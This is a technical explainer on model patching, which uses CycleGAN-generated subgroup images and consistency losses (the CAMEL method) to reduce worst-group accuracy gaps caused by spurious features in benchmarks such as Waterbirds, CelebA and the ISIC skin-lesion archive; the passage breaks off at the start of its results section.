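# Model patching: using generated data to close accuracy gaps between subgroups of a class

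## What an accuracy gap between subgroups is and how it is measured

Model patching is a method for repairing a classifier that does well on average but badly on an identifiable part of a class. A generative model makes examples of the kind that this part of the class lacks, and the classifier then retrains on both the real and the generated examples. Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Model Patching*. One classifier they wanted to repair sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant.

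The photographs come from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found a coloured, elliptical object beside the lesion in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. They identify the objects as colour calibration charts, though Goel and colleagues, among others, call them bandages. The objects carry no medical information, but a network trained on these images learns to treat them as a sign of "benign", as Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) had already found in *Interpretations are useful*.

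To see how much their classifier depended on the bandage, Nauta and colleagues pasted bandages into 361 malignant test images. The classifier then recognised 19.1% of them as malignant, down from 88.6%. It was right on 99.9% of benign images with a bandage and 53.7% of those without. The bandage explains only part of that 46-point difference. When the researchers painted artificial skin over the bandages, accuracy on those benign images fell only to 78.8%. They suspect that bandages appear more often beside lesions that are easy to classify as benign.

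People can erase such marks by hand and retrain the model, but a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab calls this extremely laborious. Model patching is meant to automate the work.

### Terms and measures

A class is the label the classifier must predict, here benign or malignant. A subgroup is the part of a class that shares an attribute, such as benign lesions with a bandage. Many papers call this a group. The bandage is a spurious feature, which means it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it.

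Classifiers pick up spurious features because of how people normally train them. Ordinary training (papers abbreviate it ERM, for empirical risk minimisation) looks for the classifier $f$ with the lowest average error over all $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the prediction for example $x_i$ is from its label $y_i$. The formula does not take subgroups into account, so a feature that helps on 99% of the data can lower the average loss even if it ruins the predictions for a subgroup that makes up the other 1%.

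Average accuracy hides the damage for the same reason, so researchers report two other figures. Worst-group accuracy, which Goel and colleagues call robust accuracy, is the classifier's accuracy on whichever subgroup, of any class, it handles worst. The subgroup gap is calculated within a single class, as the accuracy on its best subgroup minus the accuracy on its worst. In the skin example, the gap for benign lesions is the 46 points above. Neither figure determines the other. For example, a classifier that gets 60% of every subgroup right has a subgroup gap of zero and a worst-group accuracy of 60%.

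Both figures cover only the subgroups that somebody has labeled and has images of. The skin archive has no images of malignant lesions with bandages, so Nauta and colleagues had to create some before they could measure the most dangerous error. The archive also contains other shortcuts. *CAMEO* (2026) points out that clinicians lay rulers beside lesions that worry them, so a ruler is associated with malignancy whatever the lesion looks like. Dark corners left by some devices and the tone of the surrounding skin can mislead a classifier in a similar way. A balanced test set from the same source does not reveal any of these shortcuts. Bandages remain the usual example because they are easy to see and count, and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) again uses them as a test case.

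### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most of the research uses a dataset in which the spurious feature was added deliberately. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built this dataset, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 95% of each kind of bird has its usual background in the training set, while each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set.

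| Subgroup | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of a classifier that looks only at the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

A classifier that uses only the background, predicting "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water, gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. On the test set it gets 2,897 of 5,794 right, or 50%. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%, and the subgroup gap is 100 percentage points in both classes. Real networks don't rely on the background so completely, but one that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3% and only 60.0% on its worst subgroup.

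That 97.3% needs a warning. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four test accuracies by each subgroup's share of the training set, and under this convention even the background-only classifier would score 95% on average. The aggregate accuracy in Goel and colleagues is the plain share of test images that the classifier gets right, so it comes out lower for the same classifier. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the choice. (Some later papers also print the training counts with the two kinds of bird swapped. The subgroup of 56 is waterbirds on land.)

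The second benchmark, CelebA, consists of celebrity photographs. The classifier must predict whether the person is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. The training set has 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women, and 1,387 blond men. Men make up under 6% of the blond class.

Gender is a weaker shortcut here than the background is in Waterbirds. The rule "women are blond, men are not" is right for only 55% of the training images, while always answering "not blond" is right for 85%. Gender can still tip doubtful cases, since 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men are. Goel and colleagues strengthened the correlation by keeping only 4,054 of the non-blond women, which raised the gender rule's accuracy to 94%. Scores on their version and on the full dataset therefore measure somewhat different things, even though the test images are the same.

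### Methods that use only real data

Researchers could narrow these gaps before anyone tried generated images. The simplest way is resampling, which changes how often training uses each subgroup. One form, subsampling, discards images until every subgroup is as small as the smallest. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) recommends trying subsampling first, partly because it is fast.

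The other form keeps every image and draws from each subgroup equally often. In a pass of 4,795 draws, each of the 56 waterbirds on land appears about 21 times. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, object that such repetition reduces effective diversity and encourages overfitting. A large network can memorise those 56 images and still use the background to classify everything else. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) provides evidence for this concern. Larger networks made more errors on the worst subgroup with reweighting, which also balances the subgroups without discarding anything, but fewer with subsampling.

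Group DRO (the letters stand for distributionally robust optimisation) changes the goal of training. In place of the average error over all examples, it minimises the average error of the worst subgroup:

$$\min_f \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

where $\hat P_g$ is the training data of subgroup $g$. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for every subgroup. At each step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's subgroup by more the larger the error, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and then adjusts the network in proportion to the subgroup's weight. Subgroups with large errors thus come to dominate the training.

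Once a large network fits every training image perfectly, no subgroup does worse than another in training, so group DRO's weights have no gap to correct. With default settings, group DRO and ordinary training both scored near-perfectly in training on CelebA but got only 41.1% of its worst subgroup right at test time. Group DRO did better than ordinary training only when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either with a much stronger penalty on large network weights or by stopping the training early.

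Last-layer retraining is based on the idea that the gap comes from a network's final layer, which weighs the features and gives the answer, rather than from the features themselves. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 95% or 100% of training images showed the bird on its usual background. Worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% to 73.8% to 38.4% as that share rose. On birds against plain grey, the same three networks all scored about 94%. So even the network that had never seen a bird on an unusual background had learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer relied too much on the background.

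This is the basis for a remedy called deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR trains a network in the ordinary way, discards the final layer, freezes the rest, and fits a new final layer on a small set with the same number of images from each subgroup. Kirichenko and colleagues take this set from the validation data, which on Waterbirds has enough images for 133 per subgroup. They fit the layer ten times on different balanced subsets and average the results. A penalty drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

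All of these methods need subgroup labels, even if only to choose their settings. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues picked models by average validation accuracy, every method they tried lost at least 10 points of worst-group accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks. None of the methods adds new images to the 56 existing ones of waterbirds on land.

Two kinds of image generator recur in this research. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the first improves until the second can no longer tell them apart. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains, usually guided by a text prompt or a label.

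### How far to trust a worst-group score

A subgroup that is rare in the training set is usually rare in the test set as well, so worst-group accuracy tends to rest on few images. CelebA's test set has 19,962 photographs, of which 180 show blond men. Suppose a classifier gets 84% of those 180 right. The standard error of a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ cases is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.84\times 0.16}{180}}\approx 0.027$$

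and the 95% margin is about twice that, a little over 5 points either way. The accuracy on blond men in general could be anything from roughly 79% to 89%. The Wilson interval, a formula that behaves better for small samples and that the statistical toolbox *meval* (2025) uses, gives 78% to 89%.

Reducing the margin to 2 points at this accuracy would take about 1,300 blond men. Higher accuracies require fewer cases for the same margin, but still far more than 180. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives 480 cases for a margin of 2 points around 95%, and 1,840 for a margin of 1 point. Waterbirds has 642 test images in each of its smaller subgroups, which gives a margin of about 3 points at 84%. Sagawa and colleagues balanced its test set partly for this reason, and could do so only because they were making the images themselves.

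When two methods are tested on the same 180 men, only the photographs on which they disagree help show which method is better. If they disagree on 20, the better method would have to classify at least 15 of those correctly for a two-sided sign test to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. That is a lead of 10 photographs, or 5.6 percentage points. A lead of 2 points is three or four photographs.

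The plus-or-minus figures in most results tables do not include this sampling error. They give the spread over repeated training runs, typically three or five. Every run uses the same test images, so adding runs does not reduce the error that comes from having so few images of blond men. The spread between runs can also be large. Over five runs per method, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found standard deviations on CelebA from 1.1 to 7.7 points. Among methods that train with subgroup labels, they found a statistically significant difference on only one of four benchmarks, a text dataset. Unlike most, Sagawa and colleagues report the sampling error, giving a standard deviation of 2.3 points for their best CelebA score of 88.9%. Reporting the lowest subgroup score also introduces a small bias. If several subgroups were equally easy, chance would still put one of them at the bottom, most likely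 the smallest, and its score would be lower than its true accuracy.

Even a precisely estimated worst-group accuracy does not show a classifier's precision, the share of its positive answers that are correct. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. For example, a classifier that is right on 90% of the blond men and 90% of the 7,535 non-blond men in CelebA's test set would find 162 blond men and wrongly call about 754 other men blond. Fewer than one in five of the men it called blond would be blond, yet its worst-group accuracy could still be 90%.

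### Two causes of a gap

A classifier can fail on a subgroup because it has seen too few examples of it, or because some feature of the subgroup points to the wrong class. Yang and colleagues separate these causes by splitting an input $x$ into core features, which mark the class, and an attribute $a$, which does not. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of label $y$ as

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

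A misleading correlation enters through the middle factor. The Waterbirds counts show the size of this factor when the bird itself is ignored. Waterbirds are 23% of the training images. Water is the background for 95% of waterbirds but only 26% of all birds, so the factor is about 3.7, and a water background alone raises the probability of "waterbird" from 23% to 85%. In the test set, this increase favors the wrong class for every landbird on water.

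A classifier can also do badly on a subgroup because it is rare, even without a spurious correlation. If only 1% of the photographs of each kind of bird were taken at dusk, the lighting would not help predict the label, but a classifier might still do badly at dusk because it had few such photographs to learn from. Yang and colleagues call this attribute imbalance. They judge that MIMIC-CXR, a large chest X-ray dataset, has attribute imbalance but no spurious correlation, that CelebA has a spurious correlation but no attribute imbalance, and that Waterbirds has both. The distinction matters because the methods they tested helped with some types of shift and not with others.

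Generated images could in principle address either cause. Breaking a misleading correlation depends on the number of images in each subgroup. Adding 3,314 images of landbirds on water and 1,001 of waterbirds on land would split each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, so the background would no longer predict the label. The images could be fairly rough, as long as the bird still looks like its class and the generator leaves no artifact that a classifier could use as a new shortcut. But resampling real photographs also breaks the correlation, so a generator is worth using only if it offers something beyond balance.

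Generated images would need to add variety, which is also what a scarce subgroup needs. A generator trained only on the 56 waterbirds on land could do no more than recombine what those images show. It could add more variety by changing the backgrounds of the 1,057 waterbirds on water, or by drawing on the far larger image collections used to train general-purpose generators. Waterbirds is probably a poor dataset for finding this benefit, since the networks of Kirichenko and colleagues already recognised the birds well enough.

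The case for generation is clearest when a subgroup has no examples, as with malignant lesions with a bandage in the skin archive. Resampling, group DRO and last-layer retraining all need examples from the subgroup to reweight. Rieger and colleagues, in one comparison, instead dropped every bandaged image from training, which removes nearly half the benign photographs. Without new photographs, only generated or edited images can fill the empty subgroup.

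## Turning an example from one subgroup into another with CycleGAN

CAMEL (CycleGAN Augmented Model Patching), a 2020 method by Goel and colleagues, makes images by editing existing ones. Its first stage turns a landbird in a forest into the same landbird on a lake, or a blond woman into a blond man. The second stage trains the classifier on these edited images.

Nobody has photographs of the same bird on both land and water, so a network must learn the edit from two unpaired sets of images, such as landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) designed CycleGAN for this situation in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. It trains four networks at once. One translator, $G$, turns land pictures into water pictures, and another, $F$, does the reverse. Each translator has a discriminator, the second network of a GAN, which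 compares the translator's output with real photographs from the set that the translator imitates.

### The three losses

Let $a$ be a photograph from the land pile $A$ and $b$ one from the water pile $B$. The adversarial loss for $G$ is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(G,D_B)=\mathbb E_{b}[\log D_B(b)]+\mathbb E_{a}[\log(1-D_B(G(a)))]$$

where $D_B$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a picture is real. Training adjusts $D_B$ to raise this quantity and $G$ to lower it. $F$ and its discriminator $D_A$ have a matching loss. (In practice Zhu and colleagues use squared errors instead of logarithms, because training is then more stable.)

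This loss doesn't tie the output to the input. $G$ could turn every landbird into a convincing picture of some other landbird on water, and the loss would be just as low. The cycle-consistency loss therefore requires a translation there and back to return the original picture:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cyc}}=\mathbb E_{a}\lVert F(G(a))-a\rVert_1+\mathbb E_{b}\lVert G(F(b))-b\rVert_1$$

The double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences between pixels. The identity loss penalises a translator for changing a picture that already belongs to its target pile:

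$$\mathcal L_{\text{id}}=\mathbb E_{b}\lVert G(b)-b\rVert_1+\mathbb E_{a}\lVert F(a)-a\rVert_1$$

Without it, Zhu and colleagues found, a translator from Monet's paintings to photographs often turned daytime scenes into sunsets. The full objective adds the three:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(G,D_B)+\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(F,D_A)+10\,\mathcal L_{\text{cyc}}+\lambda_{\text{id}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{id}}$$

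Goel and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{id}}$ to 1 on Waterbirds and CelebA and to 10 on the skin photographs.

Given a photograph of a sparrow in a bamboo forest, $G$ repaints the bamboo as a lake. If stalks still show through the water, $D_B$ gives the picture a low score, and training changes $G$ to remove them. $F$ then turns the lake back into bamboo, and the cycle loss compares the result with the original. If $G$ had replaced the sparrow with a different bird, $F$ would have lacked the information to restore the sparrow, and the difference would have been large. $F$ also receives the original photograph directly and should leave it unchanged, because it already shows a bird on land.

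The bamboo has disappeared from the lake picture too, and $F$ is supposed to restore it exactly. The networks can satisfy both losses if $G$ leaves a faint trace of the bamboo in the water. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, describes an experiment in which CycleGAN learned to hide features of the source image in its output. So a good reconstruction of the original image does not prove that the translation was faithful, and a classifier might even learn to use the hidden trace of the old background.

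After training, every training image passes through both translators, which produce one generated version of it for each subgroup. On Waterbirds, this adds 1,057 generated waterbirds on land to the 56 real ones.

### Why each translator stays inside one class

A translator learns to match all the features of its target images, including those that should stay the same. In the version of CelebA that Goel and colleagues use, 85% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men. A discriminator trained on all the men would get few real images with blond hair, so it would learn to treat blond hair as a sign that an image is generated. The female-to-male translator would then learn to darken the hair. The image would still be labeled "blond", so the classifier would train on a wrong label.

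Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) produced this failure deliberately in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They trained CycleGANs to convert brain scans from one type of MRI to another. Half of the source scans showed a tumour, and the researchers varied the share of target scans with tumours from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. As that share rose, a separate classifier found tumours in more of the translated scans, including scans of healthy tissue. When no target scans had tumours, the CycleGAN removed them from the source scans. The classifier was only 80% accurate, but the added and missing tumours are visible in the published examples. The researchers warn doctors against interpreting such images, but don't object to using them as extra training data.

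Goel and colleagues avoided the problem by training one CycleGAN on blond people and another on non-blond people. Every man in the first CycleGAN's training images is blond, so darkening the hair would make a translation less convincing. On a dataset of handwritten digits, where the classes are even and odd and one subgroup has a zigzag drawn over the digit, they trained a single CycleGAN for both classes but used 100 even and 100 odd digits from each subgroup. The two subgroups' training sets need the same mix of classes, and using a single class is the simplest way to ensure it.

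This preserves the class label but not necessarily other features of the image. If bandages tend to appear beside the easier benign lesions, as Nauta and colleagues suspected, a translator that adds a bandage may also make the lesion look more obviously benign.

### Coupled sets

This editing is based on the idea that every image has counterparts in the other subgroups of its class. Goel and colleagues define a coupled set as examples from one class, one per subgroup, that share class features and differ only in subgroup features. For example, a handwritten 3 and the same 3 with a zigzag over it form a coupled set, as do images of the same sparrow in a forest and on a lake.

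Besides resemblance, the formal definition requires that every example belong to exactly one coupled set and that all members of a set be equally likely. This amounts to assuming that, within a class, the class features are independent of the subgroup. Among landbirds, for example, knowing that a photograph was taken on water would not help you predict which landbird is in it.

Goel and colleagues note that training data will typically violate the assumption because some subgroups are rare. They intend it for a test distribution in which all subgroups are equally likely and equally important. Waterbirds comes close to satisfying it, because any of its pasted birds could have gone on either background. The assumption is also plausible for bandages, since a doctor could place one beside any lesion. It is harder to apply to gender, because it isn't clear what the male counterpart of a particular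 blond woman would look like, or whether there is only one, though CycleGAN still produces a single image.

The translators produce approximate coupled sets. The second stage uses these sets in a consistency loss, which penalises the classifier for giving different predictions to members of the same set. Goel, Gu and colleagues warn in a blog post, *Automating the Art of Data Augmentation*, that simply training on the translated images can fail, because translations typically contain artifacts that may distort class information.

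### Where translation fails

CycleGAN needs a subgroup label for every image and some examples of each subgroup, so it cannot fill the skin archive's empty subgroup, malignant lesions with a bandage. Goel and colleagues translate only benign images. Someone could apply their bandage translator to malignant lesions, but it has learned to produce benign ones, and Cohen and colleagues' experiment suggests it might remove signs of malignancy.

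A few examples may not be enough either. Most of the image sets Zhu and colleagues used had between 400 and a few thousand images. On Waterbirds, Goel and colleagues had 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (The appendix to their paper assigns these numbers to the wrong classes.) They used equally small samples of the common subgroups, so the landbird translators learned from 184 of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training went through these images 4,000 times, varied only by random flips and slight crops. A discriminator could memorise 56 photographs in that time, and it would then reward $G$ for copying those backgrounds.

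*RealPatch* (Romiti, Inskip and colleagues, 2022), which pairs real images instead of generating new ones, reports that CycleGAN adds artifacts to Waterbirds images and often removes the bird when translating from land to water. The discriminator's design may be part of the reason. In Zhu and colleagues' version, it classifies overlapping 70 by 70 pixel patches as real or fake, and a patch of plain water looks real even if it should contain a bird. Only the cycle loss would then penalise the missing bird, and the generator can satisfy that loss by hiding a trace of the bird in the image.

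Even with 1,000 images per subgroup on CelebA, training was so unstable that Goel and colleagues looked through samples from several checkpoints and picked the best model by eye. That works for faces, where anybody can see that a picture is wrong, but a subtle change to a skin lesion would be much harder to notice. Repeating the training can also change the result. In *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* (2023), researchers retrained CycleGANs with identical settings on scans of a tumour of the hearing and balance nerve, and the tumour's appearance varied unacceptably from one run to the next.

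Zhu and colleagues found that CycleGAN often succeeds at changing colours and textures but has little success changing shapes. For example, their dog-to-cat translator barely changed the dog. Replacing a forest with a lake mostly requires changing colour and texture, but turning a woman's face into a man's may also require some change of shape.

Another limit is the number of models to train. A class with $k$ subgroups needs a CycleGAN for every pair, or $k(k-1)/2$ in total. Five subgroups need ten CycleGANs, which means 20 translators and 20 discriminators for a single class. Romiti and colleagues call the approach impractical for a dataset with 211 classes, which would need 211 CycleGANs even with two subgroups per class. Goel and colleagues suggest StarGAN, a single network that translates between many subgroups, as an alternative. But the choice of generator affects the final classifier.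 When Goel and colleagues replaced CycleGAN with a variant called Augmented CycleGAN, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about 4 points.

### Other generators of the period

*Contrastive Examples for Addressing the Tyranny of the Majority* (Sharmanska, Hendricks and colleagues, 2020) used StarGAN in a similar way, to give every CelebA face three counterparts with gender, age or both changed. It then trained a classifier to recognise smiles. The generator handled both classes without class labels, so it lacked the protection against changing the class that CAMEL gets from training within one class.

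The counterparts still reduced the average difference in true positive rate between the four groups of people from 6.7 to 3.5 points, and the difference in false positive rate from 6.4 to 2.8. Overall accuracy dropped from 89.7% to 88.9%. But reweighting the real images reduced the same two differences to 2.7 and 3.1 points, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer generated faces.

Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) worked with a single GAN in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*. Their GAN turns a vector $z$ of 512 random numbers into a face, and small changes to the vector change the face. Hats and glasses often go together in the training photographs, so moving $z$ in the direction that adds glasses also adds a hat. To prevent this, the researchers fit one linear classifier for the target attribute (hat), with direction $w_t$, and one for the attribute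 they want to vary (glasses), with direction $w_g$ and intercept $b_g$. Both directions have length 1. They then compute a partner for each vector:

$$z'=z-2\,\frac{w_g^{\top}z+b_g}{1-(w_g^{\top}w_t)^2}\,\bigl(w_g-(w_g^{\top}w_t)\,w_t\bigr)$$

The bracket on the right is the glasses direction with its hat component removed, so moving along it leaves the hat score unchanged. The factor in front sets how far to move so that the glasses score changes sign. The two faces then form something like a coupled set, and the same GAN works for every pair of attributes.

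Adding 160,000 such pairs to CelebA reduced the difference in false negative rates between men and women from 16.7 to 13.9 points, averaged over 14 attributes whose labels did not seem to depend on gender. Each figure had a margin of error of about 5 points. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added only the unmodified generated faces, without their partners, the fairness measures were worse than with real images alone, perhaps because the GAN had reproduced the correlations in its training data.

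The method worked best when neither gender made up more than about 70% of the people with an attribute. Above that threshold, it left a difference of 23.9 points, compared with 14.9 for a method that uses only real images. Blond hair in CelebA is well above the threshold.

*Better May Not Be Fairer* (Chiu, Chen and Ma, 2023) presents FlowAug, a method that alters images without a target subgroup. It uses a flow, a network whose steps can be reversed, to split an image into a global part (roughly its style and colours) and a local part (roughly its shapes). It then adds noise to the global part, or mixes it with that of another image, and reassembles the image. FlowAug needs no subgroup labels, but it can't generate examples of a chosen subgroup, such as landbirds on water.

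To test FlowAug, Chiu and colleagues labeled the background colours of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, accuracy within a class typically had a standard deviation of 2.24 points across background colours. The best version of FlowAug reduced this to 1.65. The weakest reduced it to 1.99, slightly worse than the 1.91 from blanking out part of each image. Mixing the local parts instead raised the standard deviation to 2.50 and lowered overall accuracy, which supports the view that the class information is mostly in the local part.

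Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs and flows for generating subgroup examples, partly because they don't have to learn what a subgroup looks like from only a few images, such as 56 photographs of waterbirds on land.

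## Training the classifier to give one answer across subgroups

In CAMEL's second stage, a classifier trains on the real images and their CycleGAN translations. One part of the training objective lowers the error on the worst subgroup of each class, and the other penalises the classifier for changing its prediction when only the subgroup changes.

### The worst subgroup of each class

Group DRO compares all subgroups at once and works on whichever has the highest average error. Goel and colleagues look for the worst subgroup within each class, then average over the classes:

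$$\mathcal L_{\text{SGDRO}}=\mathbb E_{y}\Bigl[\max_{z\in Z_y}\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\hat P_z}\,\ell(f(x),y)\Bigr]$$

Here $Z_y$ is the set of subgroups of class $y$, and $\hat P_z$ is the training data of subgroup $z$. Suppose the average error is 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.5 for landbirds on water, 0.9 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for waterbirds on water. Group DRO would minimise only the 0.9 error, and would not try to reduce the landbird errors until it fell to 0.5. The class-conditional objective minimises the average of the worst subgroup errors in each class, 0.5 and 0.9 (if both classes count equally), so it works on both classes at once. This matters most when one class is harder than the other, because group DRO could then focus mostly on the harder class even if there were no gap between that class's subgroups.

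CAMEL also uses a correction from Sagawa and colleagues, who add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training error of each subgroup, where $n_g$ is the number of images in it. Models tend to do much worse in testing than in training on small subgroups, and the correction allows for this gap during training. With $C=2$, the value CAMEL uses on Waterbirds, the correction adds 0.27 to the error for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the error for the 3,498 landbirds on land. In Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO experiments, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

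### The consistency loss

In the formulas, the translated images enter only through the consistency loss. For each training image $x$, the first stage has produced one version $\tilde x_z$ for every subgroup of its class. The classifier gives each version a list of class probabilities $f(\tilde x_z)$, and $\tilde m$ is the average of these lists. The self-consistency loss measures how far the $k$ predictions are from their average:

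$$\mathcal L_s=\frac1k\sum_{z\in Z_y}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(\tilde x_z)\,\|\,\tilde m\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

Self-consistency alone would leave a loophole. The classifier could recognise generated images by their artifacts, treat all of them alike, and go on using the background in real photographs. The translation-consistency loss therefore compares the prediction for the real image with the same average:

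$$\mathcal L_t=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,\tilde m\bigr)$$

The full objective averages the two losses and adds them to the classification error with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CAMEL}}=\mathcal L_{\text{SGDRO}}+\lambda\cdot\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\bigl[\mathcal L_s+\mathcal L_t\bigr]$$

If the classifier gives the land version of a landbird photograph probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for landbird and waterbird, and gives the water version (0.6, 0.4), the average is (0.75, 0.25). The two predictions' divergences from that average are 0.072 and 0.054, so the self-consistency loss is about 0.063. With $\lambda=100$, the value Goel and colleagues chose for Waterbirds, this disagreement adds about 3.2 to the objective. If the original photograph also gets (0.9, 0.1), translation consistency adds another 3.6.

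These penalties are large for a classifier that is right both times. Its usual classification error, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class, is 0.11 for the land version and 0.51 for the water version. The consistency loss could fall to zero if the classifier became either more confident about the bird on water or less confident about the bird on land. Only the classification error favours the higher confidence. On CelebA, where $\lambda$ is 5, the same self-consistency loss would add just 0.16.

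### A bound on what the prediction reveals

Goel and colleagues support the consistency loss with a theorem about the mutual information $I(\hat Y;Z\mid[X])$. Here $\hat Y$ is a label drawn at random using the classifier's probabilities, $Z$ is the subgroup and $[X]$ is the coupled set. The mutual information measures how much you could learn about the subgroup from the label if you already knew the coupled set. For example, if the classifier gives the same probabilities for a bird on land and on water, someone who already knows which bird is in the picture learns nothing about the background from the label.

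Earlier methods aimed for a weaker condition, which conditions only on the class. Suppose the classifier gives one landbird a probability of 0.9 on land and 0.6 on water, and gives another 0.6 on land and 0.9 on water. The average is 0.75 on both backgrounds, so across these two birds the predicted label is independent of the background. Conditioning on the coupled set reveals that the background still changes the prediction for each bird.

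An earlier method, class-conditional domain adversarial training (CDAT), adds a network trained to predict the subgroup from the classifier's features, while the classifier is trained to produce features that make this prediction hard. Goel and colleagues show that CDAT minimises a lower bound on the class-level mutual information. The mutual information can stay large even as this bound shrinks, so they looked for an upper bound.

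Their proof begins with a single coupled set. A coin flip chooses one of its two members, and a label is then drawn using the classifier's probabilities for that member. The mutual information between the label and the coin equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) of the two predictions, which is their average KL divergence from their mean. The self-consistency loss uses the same formula. For the landbird above, it gives 0.063, and the maximum is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. If researchers had real coupled sets, the self-consistency loss would be exactly the mutual information they want to minimise.

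They have only generated versions, so the proof must get from real images to generated ones. The square root of JS behaves like a distance, which means that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the real members of the set, and $\tilde x_1$ and $\tilde x_2$ the generated ones. Then

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(f(x_1),f(x_2))}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(f(x_1),f(\tilde x_1))}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(f(\tilde x_1),f(\tilde x_2))}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(f(\tilde x_2),f(x_2))}$$

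The middle term is the square root of $\mathcal L_s$. The outer terms compare the classifier's answers on real and generated images. Those answers can't differ more than the images themselves do, since processing data never adds information. The difference between the images is, in turn, what a discriminator measures: apart from a constant, the score of the best possible discriminator equals the JS divergence between real and generated images. Writing $\mathcal L_{CG}^{1}$ and $\mathcal L_{CG}^{2}$ for these discriminator terms, then squaring and averaging over the data, gives Theorem 1:

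$$I(\hat Y;Z\mid[X])\le\mathbb E\Bigl[\Bigl(\sqrt{\mathcal L_s}+\sqrt{\mathcal L_{CG}^{1}}+\sqrt{\mathcal L_{CG}^{2}}\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

So if the generator is perfect and the consistency loss is zero, the prediction no longer depends on the subgroup.

The theorem covers only classes with two subgroups, and its assumptions don't match the experiments. In the proof, the discriminator receives an original image together with its generated version and classifies which is which. The experiments used the standard CycleGAN, whose discriminators receive one image at a time and whose cycle loss measures pixel differences, so its training objective differs from the terms in the bound.

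The bound is also loose. If a discriminator can always tell the generated image from the real one, each CycleGAN term is $\ln 2$, and the right-hand side is at least $4\ln 2\approx 2.8$. The bound then gives no information, because the mutual information with two subgroups can never exceed 0.69. Even with perfect consistency, equal CycleGAN terms would each have to be below about 0.17 for the bound to help. Translations with visible artifacts, or with the bird missing, are unlikely to produce terms that low. The theorem gives a reason to try the consistency loss, but hardly a guarantee for a trained classifier.

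Invariance also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A classifier that gives every image (0.5, 0.5) satisfies the condition, and so does one that calls every malignant lesion benign. Only the classification error penalizes wrong answers. An invariant classifier can also be more accurate on one subgroup than another if that subgroup contains easier cases, as the bandaged benign lesions may.

### Results on three benchmarks

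In 2020, Goel and colleagues compared CAMEL with ordinary training and group DRO on Waterbirds, a version of CelebA from which they had removed most non-blond women, and handwritten digits. The digit training set has 9,900 clean even digits and 9,900 odd digits with a zigzag, but only 100 clean odd digits and 100 even digits with a zigzag. The test set is balanced. For the photographs, they fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on a large, general set of images. They chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, then averaged the results of three runs.

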